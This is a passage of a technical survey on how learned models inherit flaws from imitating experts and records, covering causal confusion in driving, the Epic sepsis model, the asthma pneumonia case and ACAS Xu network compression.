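Removing race from a clinical tool can also change many decisions without clearly changing how patients fare. UTICalc estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever, and recommends taking urine through a catheter, an uncomfortable procedure, if the risk is at least 2%. In 2022, its developers replaced race with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found that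 the new version detected infections at more similar rates in Black and other children. The recommendation changed for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly towards using a catheter, and for 43 of 180 other children, mostly away from it.

Expected outcomes averaged 0.950 with both versions, on a scale that Anderson and colleagues devised. The gap between Black and other children narrowed from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant, and a sample this small could easily miss a real benefit. The scale is based on what insurers or patients would pay for each course of events, so it too uses cost as a proxy for health.

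### Old practice in language models

Language models learn from medical writing that includes both the old formulas and criticism of them. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four commercial models would repeat discredited claims about race. According to *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026), models asked how to estimate kidney function often gave the race-based equations. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* later put the same questions to Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. The model rejected false premises about lung capacity and brain size, but its answers still showed some of the behaviour that Omiye and colleagues had reported.

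Models can also pick up patterns that nobody wrote down as a rule. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients. These predictions may accurately describe American spending, but using them to judge who needs care would repeat the mistake in the care-management score.

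*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) asked two models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to write 36,000 descriptions of patients with 18 conditions. Both models typically overrepresented Black patients relative to national statistics, by a median of 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. A student or a new model trained on such cases could learn to associate those conditions with Black patients more strongly than the facts justify.

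The best comparison with clinicians concerns a bias called diagnostic overshadowing, in which a patient's history of trauma distracts clinicians from the main symptoms. In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the same cases that 232 mental health professionals had judged in an earlier study. The patients had symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder or substance abuse. After their symptoms began, some were in a car accident or were sexually assaulted, but none had symptoms that justified a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

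Adding a trauma to a case raised every model's rating of the likelihood of PTSD by 2.3 to 5 points on a seven-point scale. Some increase may be reasonable, since PTSD is more common among people who have experienced trauma. When the models had to choose one diagnosis, three were right every time. The fourth, Llama 3, chose PTSD for 37.5% of its obsessive-compulsive cases, and only when the case included a sexual assault. Overall, the models were less biased than the professionals.

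The models may have done better because their training text included diagnostic criteria as well as clinicians' habits, though the experiment did not test this. The cases were short and contained enough information to make the right diagnosis. Real patients may mention a trauma first and their other symptoms later, or not at all. All four models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the much more capable models in use by late 2026.

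## Copying the action without the reason for it

A system that imitates an expert can go wrong even when the expert's decisions are sound and the records of them are accurate, because the records show what the expert did but not why. Causal confusion occurs when an imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the usual example, in which two identical neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks match the recordings closely, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

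### Why the loss rewards the wrong cue

Suppose the recordings have ten frames a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for five seconds. In each frame, the brake light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. A rule of braking whenever the light is on is therefore wrong in only two of the 600 frames each minute, when the driver starts and stops braking, so it matches the driver 99.7% of the time. A model that looks for pedestrians and red lights but misreads one frame in 100 matches only 99%, so behaviour cloning favours the brake-light rule. A car following that rule on the road would never brake, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

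Covering the dashboard removes the shortcut, so the network has to learn from the road. In the arrest example, an extra input did harm because the labels were biased. The labels here are correct, but the dashboard still does harm because the network can use it to predict them without learning from the road.

More recordings of the same kind may not help. A thousand more hours would contain many more minutes like this one, and the rule would still match 99.7% of frames. A network that used both the light and the road could get the remaining frames right, but they are only 1 in 300, so training only weakly favors using both.

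### Stopped cars and repeated actions

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known versions of this failure. In the inertia problem, a driving model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light produces 300 frames with a speed of zero, and in all but the last the right action is to keep waiting. A model that relies on speed may therefore never pull away. In the copycat problem, a model that receives its recent observations learns to repeat its last action, because most actions last longer than one frame. This can happen even when developers don't supply the last action, because a few successive images reveal it.

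De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the networks' inputs in several simulated tasks. In Atari games, they displayed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the trained networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The networks that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the others but scored fewer points.

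De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. A model that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove about half as far, 145 against 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so that difference is less certain.

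### How small mistakes compound

A driver's decisions affect what comes next, whereas a wrong decision on one loan application does not change the next application. If a copy of an expert driver steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the kerb. The expert never drove there, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover, and the copy is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic limits on the damage. Let $T$ be the number of decisions in a task (the "horizon") and $\epsilon$ the copy's error rate in situations that the expert encountered. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost, then behaviour cloning guarantees only that

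$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The horizon appears squared because there are $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Ross and colleagues mention a system that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If its error rate is 1% when it receives the correct previous item, it would make one mistake on average over 100 steps. If it works from its own outputs, one wrong item makes the following ones wrong until another mistake cancels it, and their formula gives about 29 mistakes over 100 steps but only about 0.5 over 10.

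Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and developers train a copy on the recordings.
2. The copy performs the task, and developers record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the right action.
4. Developers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new copy on everything, and repeat.

After enough rounds, at least one of the copies satisfies

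$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon + \text{a constant},$$

where $\epsilon$ now refers to situations that the copies themselves reached. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. It is small if the expert can steer back into the lane within a few steps. If one mistake can send the car off a cliff, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

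The two limits can differ enormously. The simulated car in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. With one error in 10,000 decisions and $u = 1$, the linear term for a one-minute drive is 0.12 and the quadratic term is 144. These are worst cases, and many cloned systems do much better. DAgger is also demanding for the expert, who must say how to steer a car that is not responding to the expert's steering.

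*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) qualified the comparison. The classic limit takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given, but a longer demonstration contains more examples, so the error rate should fall as the horizon grows. The paper instead counts complete demonstrations. Suppose there are $n$ of them, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies matches the expert exactly. Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss then has an extra cost of at most roughly

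$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total cost of one attempt. If every step can cost up to 1, then $R = T$ and the limit grows linearly, without any further help from the expert. If the only cost is a single charge for a crash, then $R = 1$ and the horizon drops out. The paper also showed that, without further assumptions about the policies, methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this in general.

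The two limits are compatible. If $n$ demonstrations supply $nT$ examples and the error rate $\epsilon$ falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, then $T^2\epsilon$ grows only as $T/n$. The newer result requires that the copy can represent the expert's policy, which it often cannot do if, for example, the expert sees things that the copy does not.

### Confounding or distribution shift?

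Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. De Haan and colleagues blame confounding, in which a common cause makes two things occur together although neither causes the other. They say the previous situation and action influence both what the driver sees and what the driver does now. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

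Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reply that nothing is hidden in the tasks de Haan and colleagues studied. They blame covariate shift, in which the copy's actions lead it into a different mix of situations from the one it was trained on. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a model able to represent the expert's policy, behaviour cloning would recover that policy.

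The braking example helps illustrate their disagreement. In the recordings, the driver brakes in 98% of the frames in which the light is on. If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would be braking at only 8% of those moments, the usual rate. The gap means the light and the braking are confounded. But if the driver responds only to the road, the gap vanishes among frames that show the same road. The light is therefore a confounded cue if the camera misses the hazard, but not if the model can see everything the driver responds to. In the original example, the pedestrian is visible through the windscreen, which favours Spencer and colleagues. They accept that if a common cause were missing from the data, a copy would perform badly even with unlimited demonstrations.

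*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline prices and ticket sales, which both rise in the holidays. If the records omit the season, a system may learn that higher prices increase sales, and more records would only repeat the pattern. The system could use fuel costs to find the true effect, because they change prices without changing how many people want to fly.

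Researchers could tell distribution shift from confounding by keeping the inputs the same and adding demonstrations from the situations that the copy gets into. If the failures disappear, the cause was distribution shift. If the failures persist however much data the researchers add, but disappear once the researchers record a missing variable, the cause was confounding. Switching the light by hand and watching the expert would not help, because the light does not cause the braking under either explanation.

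Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on standard benchmarks once they stopped restricting the size of the model, as their account predicts. However, they consider those benchmarks too easy to reproduce the failures seen in real driving. For harder tasks, they propose using a simulator to find out which situations the copy reaches, then adjusting the training on existing demonstrations to account for them. This can work if the expert visited all those situations at least occasionally. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then choose the subset by asking the expert about selected situations or by trying out the resulting policies. They needed to ask the expert far fewer questions than DAgger requires.

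### Driving and robotics in 2025 and 2026

Recent driving systems still have these problems. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *DriveMLP* that one leading cloned planner lost nearly 10 points out of 100 in simulated driving when it also received the car's speed, acceleration and similar measurements. They then trained one small network on the same data in different ways. In traffic that reacted to the car, the network scored 32.4 when trained by behaviour cloning and 86.5 when it instead practised in a simulator, with a reward for staying close to the human driver's recorded path.

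The measurements that had harmed cloned planners improved the network trained in the simulator. This supports the distribution-shift explanation, because simulator training changed the situations the network learned from without revealing any hidden variable. But the gap between 32.4 and 86.5 makes cloning look weaker than it generally is. More elaborate cloned planners scored up to 83.3, and the best of them tied with the simulator-trained network when the other cars replayed their recorded movements.

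Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* that human drivers' paths vary partly for reasons that aren't visible, such as personal style, which makes it harder for a model to connect actions with their reasons. Their system learns mainly from the centre lines of lanes and the predicted movements of other vehicles. It outperformed earlier systems on a demanding simulated test, but its mean success rate was only 48.6%.

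Kieto's car is a partial counterexample. Kieto trained a small network by behaviour cloning on 3.3 hours of simulated driving. The network received recent images and speed as inputs, but not past control settings. It then drove for hours without a collision, although Kieto describes this as an observation, not a controlled measurement. The car was alone on the road and only 2% of its training examples involved braking, so the inertia problem had little chance to appear. The demonstrations also began slightly off-centre, which may have taught the network to make small corrections.

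In robotics, Guo and colleagues studied a robot whose main model stays fixed while a small add-on learns from a human operator's corrections. If the main model would move the arm to 12 cm and the operator moves it to 10 cm, the add-on should learn a correction of −2. They proved that if the add-on receives the main model's action as an input, learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. The add-on can subtract the 12 it has received, but it must still predict the 10 from the camera images. More data does not remove this equivalence. With enough corrections, a clone of the operator might be good enough, but a small add-on trained on only a few is unlikely to be.

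Their solution is to withhold the main model's action from the add-on. With two hours of human data, a real robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10% to 53%. This comparison is between the whole method and the uncorrected robot, so it does not isolate the effect of withholding the input. Guo and colleagues note that asking the expert for more labels is a general but expensive fix, and that otherwise each version of the problem has so far needed its own.

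### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model trained on medical records can use these orders to predict disease without recognising the signs that worried the doctors. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

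Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score before a given cut-off time. They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders.

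| Predictions counted | AUC of Epic's model | Sepsis cases it flagged | AUC of comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | – |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 0.60 |
| Before clinicians' first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 0.51 |

Epic's model did little better than guessing on predictions made before clinicians took a blood culture, with an AUC of 0.53. Its AUC was 0.61 on predictions made before they gave fluids, which suggests that tests ordered on suspicion were especially informative.

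Only part of the decline can be due to the model's use of orders. The comparison model had no data on orders, yet its AUC fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's. Less information is available early in a stay, and a shorter period gives a patient fewer chances to receive a high score. If these effects lowered both models' AUC equally, reliance on clinicians' actions would explain about 0.06 of the decline.

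Other studies help explain why a warning that comes before the formal onset of sepsis may still be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* found that in 2023 the original model's alerts had a median lead time of zero minutes.

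Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits across four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 overall, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis. The new version so seems to depend much less on clinicians' actions, although it still raises many false alarms. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

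Clinicians in that study could see the alerts, which might have prompted some of the orders. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by hiding the scores from clinicians during 198,494 visits. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 and did not fall when they counted only predictions made before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate test. They conclude that performance did not significantly degrade before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the lactate result suggests that the model may still depend partly on that recognition.

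Both 2026 studies also have a limitation that no choice of cut-off time can remove. The Sepsis-3 definition uses orders for cultures and antibiotics to identify suspected infections. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated therefore counts as not having had it, and a model's correct warning about that patient would count as a false alarm.

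## Safety margins nobody wrote down

A copy that responds to the right cues can still be dangerous if it keeps the expert's safety margin, such as the extra space a careful driver leaves behind the car ahead, when it needs a larger one. It may also treat the margin as a rule and refuse to do things that are safe. Or the protection may have come from something outside the recorded decisions, in which case it is lost when the copy takes over.

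### How much room a copy needs

A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ travels $vt$ during the driver's reaction time $t$, then $v^2/2b$ while it brakes at rate $b$. To stop in time, the driver must start reacting at a distance of at least

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Suppose an expert drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h), reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². The expert needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop and always starts reacting 40 metres from an obstacle, which leaves 5 metres to spare. A learned controller takes 0.8 seconds to recognise the obstacle and brakes at 5 m/s², perhaps because its vehicle is heavier. It needs 16 + 40 = 56 metres to stop. If it copies the expert's 40-metre gap exactly, it has 24 metres left when its brakes engage, and it hits the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s. The expert's records don't show this risk, because they all end in a safe stop.

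A controller with better brakes than the expert has the opposite problem. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 10 m/s², it needs only 24 metres to stop. If it treats 40 metres as a legal minimum, it will turn down gaps in traffic that it could safely use.

Suppose the recorded driver was a trainee whose instructor had a second brake pedal and pressed it whenever the trainee reacted late. If the recordings cover only the trainee's pedal, they show late reactions followed by safe stops. A system trained to imitate the trainee will also react late, but it will have no instructor to brake for it.

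### A simulated expert that was too good to copy

Developers who train driving systems in simulators often have a student imitate an expert that reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator, while the student has only sensors such as cameras. This method is known as "learning by cheating". In early work, students trained on better experts drove better. Once the experts were scoring well, most developers stopped changing them and worked on the students instead.

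*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the expert that a student driving model imitates, starting with PDM-Lite, a set of hand-written rules that brakes when exact data predict a collision. PDM-Lite can pass other vehicles very closely because it has their exact speeds, but a student that has to estimate those speeds needs more room. PDM-Lite also brakes for people the student cannot see, which can lead the student to associate the braking with the wrong cues, a problem known as causal confusion.

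The researchers changed the expert so that it drove more as if it had only the student's information:

- It ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, with allowances for weather and time of day.
- It drives no faster than the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby vehicles, whichever is lower, because the student cannot always see the signs.
- It brakes for visible hazards nearby, instead of only for predicted collisions.
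- It slows down at night and in heavy rain.
- When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as larger than they are.

Nguyen and colleagues then recorded a new dataset with the same routes and amount of driving, and trained the same student network on it. Its driving score, out of 100, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction.

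| Driver | Long routes (about 2 km) | Short routes (about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student of the modified expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Original expert | 73 | 97.0 |
| Modified expert | 73 | 96.8 |

The student's score on long routes rose by half with the same network and the same amount of data. Each student score is an average over three trained models, and the gain is much larger than the variation among them. Scores on short routes improved much less, perhaps because a car meets fewer rare hazards in 150 metres.

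On long routes, the modified expert scored the same as the original but completed 93% of the distance on average, compared with 100%, so it probably committed fewer or less serious infractions. On short routes, it finished 96.6% of drives without any infraction, up from 92.3% for the original.

The researchers simultaneously changed what the expert could see and how much room it left, so the experiment does not show how much of the student's gain came from wider margins. The student's score on long routes rose to 62 after further changes, including clearer route directions, more data, more sensors and a larger network. That is below the experts' 73, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to compounding errors. In a town missing from its training data, the improved student scored 4 on a related measure, while the original expert scored 58.5.

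Developers can change a rule-based expert's code, but not a human driver's eyesight or reflexes. They could ask people to drive more cautiously for the recordings, though Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach works with human demonstrations.

### When a habit looks like a rule

Another approach is to work out the expert's unwritten rule and give it to the learner, instead of training the learner to copy the expert's actions. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend making toast in your kitchen. You would not think to tell the friend to avoid breaking the plates, but a household robot might need the instruction. Developers can use inverse constraint learning to try to infer such rules from demonstrations, but they must already know what the expert was trying to achieve and be able to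 express it as a reward.

1. Developers train a policy to earn as much reward as possible, at first without any constraint.
2. They compare it with the demonstrations and look for a constraint that the policy breaks much more than the expert does.
3. They retrain the policy to earn as much reward as possible under that constraint, and repeat.

If the fastest route crosses a flower bed and the expert always walks around it, the flower bed is probably off limits. Kim and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, the procedure finds a constraint under which the learner earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. This guarantee covers the demonstrated task, but the constraint may not be the real rule.

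With only one task to learn from, the method may treat everything the expert did not do as forbidden, so a habit such as keeping a 40-metre gap becomes a rule. Kim and colleagues therefore use demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment. If the expert avoids a place during one task but visits it during another, the place cannot be forbidden. Recovering the exact constraint is much harder. Their proof that this is possible assumes that there are as many distinct expert policies as combinations of situation and action, and that the constraint keeps each expert from earning a higher reward. For a robot on a 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves, the proof would require 400 policies.

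*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proved that, even under ideal conditions, the method finds all the states from which the expert could no longer avoid the hazard, rather than the hazard alone. Engineers call the hazard the failure set and this larger region the backward reachable tube. In the braking example, the failure set is the obstacle. The expert's tube also includes every position less than 35 metres away at 20 m/s, and every position less than about 11 metres away at 10 m/s.

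The proof first shows that demonstrations cannot reveal whether an expert's rule is to avoid the obstacle or to avoid the tube. Entering the tube makes a collision inevitable, so an expert who never hits the obstacle never enters the tube either. The obstacle lies inside the tube, so staying out of the tube also means never hitting the obstacle. The best behaviour is therefore the same under either rule.

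The next step concerns how the method scores each state $s$. With an ideal classifier, the score after one round is

$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often the learner or the expert visits that state. The unconstrained learner acts with some randomness and visits every state at least occasionally. The score is therefore infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube, the states with infinite scores are exactly the tube.

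An expert who keeps a safety margin does not meet that condition. The expert in the braking example never gets closer than 40 metres at full speed, although 35 would be enough. The method would forbid the extra 5 metres along with the tube, because the expert enters neither. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee and point out that demonstrations of many tasks help. But these would not reveal the margin if the expert kept the same one in every task.

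In their experiment, two simulated cars steered around a circular obstacle, and one could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. From about 200 demonstrations by each car, the method recovered forbidden regions that resembled the tubes the researchers had calculated, with a larger region for the less agile car. A learned constraint therefore depends on the expert's car as well as the obstacle, so developers cannot simply transfer it to a vehicle that moves differently.

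Qadri and colleagues analysed three kinds of transfer, and none of them makes the new vehicle unsafe. If the expert's vehicle was agile enough to always avoid the obstacle, the learned constraint covers only the obstacle itself, and a less agile vehicle can use it without becoming too cautious. In the other two cases, the new vehicle avoids states that are safe for it. The controller in the braking example crashed because it copied the moment at which the expert reacted and did no planning, whereas their learner plans using the new vehicle's own braking ability and stays out of the inherited region. If the controller that needs 56 metres had to avoid every combination of distance and speed from which the expert would have crashed, it would have to start reacting about 58 metres away, slightly earlier than necessary.

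Qadri and colleagues suggest recording experts with several different vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them avoid, which should come closer to the obstacle itself. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead allow only behaviour that can be proved safe from the demonstrations. They treat each constraint as a limit on an average, such as four close passes an hour. If two drivers average one and three, a learner that alternates equally between their styles will average two, which is also within the limit. They prove that such mixtures form the largest set of behaviours that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task, although Lindner and colleagues did transfer their constraints to new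 tasks in a driving simulation.

The difficulty remains in recent work. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes learners that either avoid everything the expert did not do or pursue high rewards in states that may be unsafe. The paper's method evaluates each step separately, so a learner that has strayed into unfamiliar states can still learn to return to familiar ones.

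### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains that the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project also suggested that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

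The labels in this case were accurate records of outcomes. However, the outcomes depended on care that the new model's predictions could take away. The records allow a model to estimate

$$P(\text{death} \mid X, \text{usual care}),$$

where $X$ is what the hospital knows about the patient. To decide whether to send someone home, doctors need

$$P(\text{death} \mid X, \text{sent home}).$$

Suppose pneumonia kills 5% of asthma patients in intensive care and would kill 25% of them if they were treated at home. If hospitals put all of them in intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5%, and the model classes them as safe to send home. Its predictions would be accurate when tested on old records.

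The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They assumed the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could not inspect the networks to check. They knew several ways to correct that pattern and worried more about patterns nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might learn to recommend sending them home.

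In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. Their model added up a separate, visible contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features, and it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons.

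Doctors can delete the asthma term from such a model or change it so that asthma raises the risk. They cannot work out from the records how large the increase should be, because few if any asthma patients went without the extra care. Deleting the term may not fully fix the problem, since the model also uses wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could partly reveal who has asthma.

Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Slides by Caruana (2022) describe the unedited model as good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under usual care, which is what the model predicts.

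### Replacing an aircraft's collision-avoidance table

Aviation engineers write many of their margins down as numbers, so researchers can check what happens to them when a system is copied. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal version either reports "clear of conflict" or orders a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It chooses by looking up the situation in a table that scores each of the five options. The table covers 120 million situations and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for certified aircraft computers.

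Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which amounts to distillation with the table as teacher. The network was about 1,000 times smaller than the table. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it had fewer near mid-air collisions, 1.27 per 10,000 compared with the table's 1.55, probably because it interpolated smoothly between the table's entries. But it took 50 times as long to run, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, each covering part of the table. They also updated the table.

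The small networks were at first more dangerous than the updated table, and two of the system's written margins help explain why. One is a penalty that discourages the system from ending an alert too early. While an alert is active, the table lowers the score for "clear of conflict" if the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet on their current courses. The penalty stops abruptly at the edge of this zone, but the networks blurred that edge because neural networks produce continuous functions. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and used the original formula to apply it to the networks' output.

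The other margin came from outside the table, from "online costs" that the system uses to adjust the scores just before it acts on them. After a strong turn, for example, it lowers the scores of weaker options so that a strong alert does not end too soon. The networks had learned the unadjusted scores. Applying the same costs to their output had too little effect, because their training had deliberately exaggerated the gap between the best option and the rest so that the right option would still rank first.

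Suppose the table scores a weak turn at −3 and a strong turn at −4, and the online cost takes 2 points off the weak turn. The system then chooses the strong turn, by −4 to −5. If a network has stretched the scores to −2.5 and −5, the same cost leaves the weak turn ahead, by −4.5 to −5. Julian and colleagues fixed this by retraining the networks to favour whichever option was best after the online costs. They compared all the versions in 10 million simulated encounters:

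| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Chance of reversing a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| Small networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| With the penalty applied separately | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| With online costs in training as well | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The final networks were about as safe as the table on average, but simulations can miss rare failures. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can prove statements about every input within a given range, such as that the system always orders a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The program searches for an input that would make the statement false, and if none exists, the statement is proved. The search is possible because each unit in these networks either passes on a positive number or replaces a negative one with zero. Once the program has fixed which units are doing which, the network reduces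 to linear equations. With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ combinations, so the program has to rule out most of them without examining each one.

A proof about a single decision does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on a long series of decisions and on how the aircraft respond. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters. They started from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have lost vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time to find situations that would lead there. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to keep the number of cases finite, and replayed any collisions they found on the original networks.

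Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every order instantly and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Even so, they usually found a collision within a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. They could prove the rounded version safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but at 964 feet per second they found a collision with the original networks. Random testing rarely finds such cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, about 17 ended in collisions on average when the altitude difference stayed at zero, and most batches contained none when it was changing.

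The collisions Bak and Tran found could come from the table or from errors in copying it. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, one situation at a time. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of situations where the right answer was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of those that called for a turn. An overall agreement figure can hide this gap. If 95% of situations were clear, a network that matched 97% of those and 60% of the rest would still agree with the table 95% of the time. Julian and colleagues' single large network preserved 90 to 94% of turn orders, so such poor agreement is not inevitable.

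Boniol and colleagues also checked the tables against ten safety properties from the *Reluplex* work. Four failed on at least one of the five tables, even though researchers had proved several of these four for some of the networks. A copy can therefore obey a safety rule that the original breaks, though it may not do so everywhere, because the earlier proofs did not cover all 45 networks. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the safety rules should count as the correct description of the system.

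One alternative to imitation stores the decisions from ACAS Xu's tables in a format that merges repeated patterns. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any decisions. But the compressed version leaves out the scores behind those decisions, which ACAS Xu needs when it has to avoid several aircraft at once.

### Training on tighter limits

Engineers can also allow for a copy's errors by holding the demonstrator to a stricter limit than the copy must meet, a technique known as constraint tightening. If the copy must stay at least $L$ metres from an obstacle and its position is never wrong by more than $e$ metres, the demonstrator should stay at least $L + e$ metres away. In the braking example, the demonstrator should start reacting at 56 metres, or at 59 if the copy may misjudge distances by 3 metres. The enlarged vehicles in Nguyen and colleagues' simulator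 work the same way. If the demonstrator treats an oncoming car as a metre wider on each side, a copy that misplaces the car by half a metre still has room.

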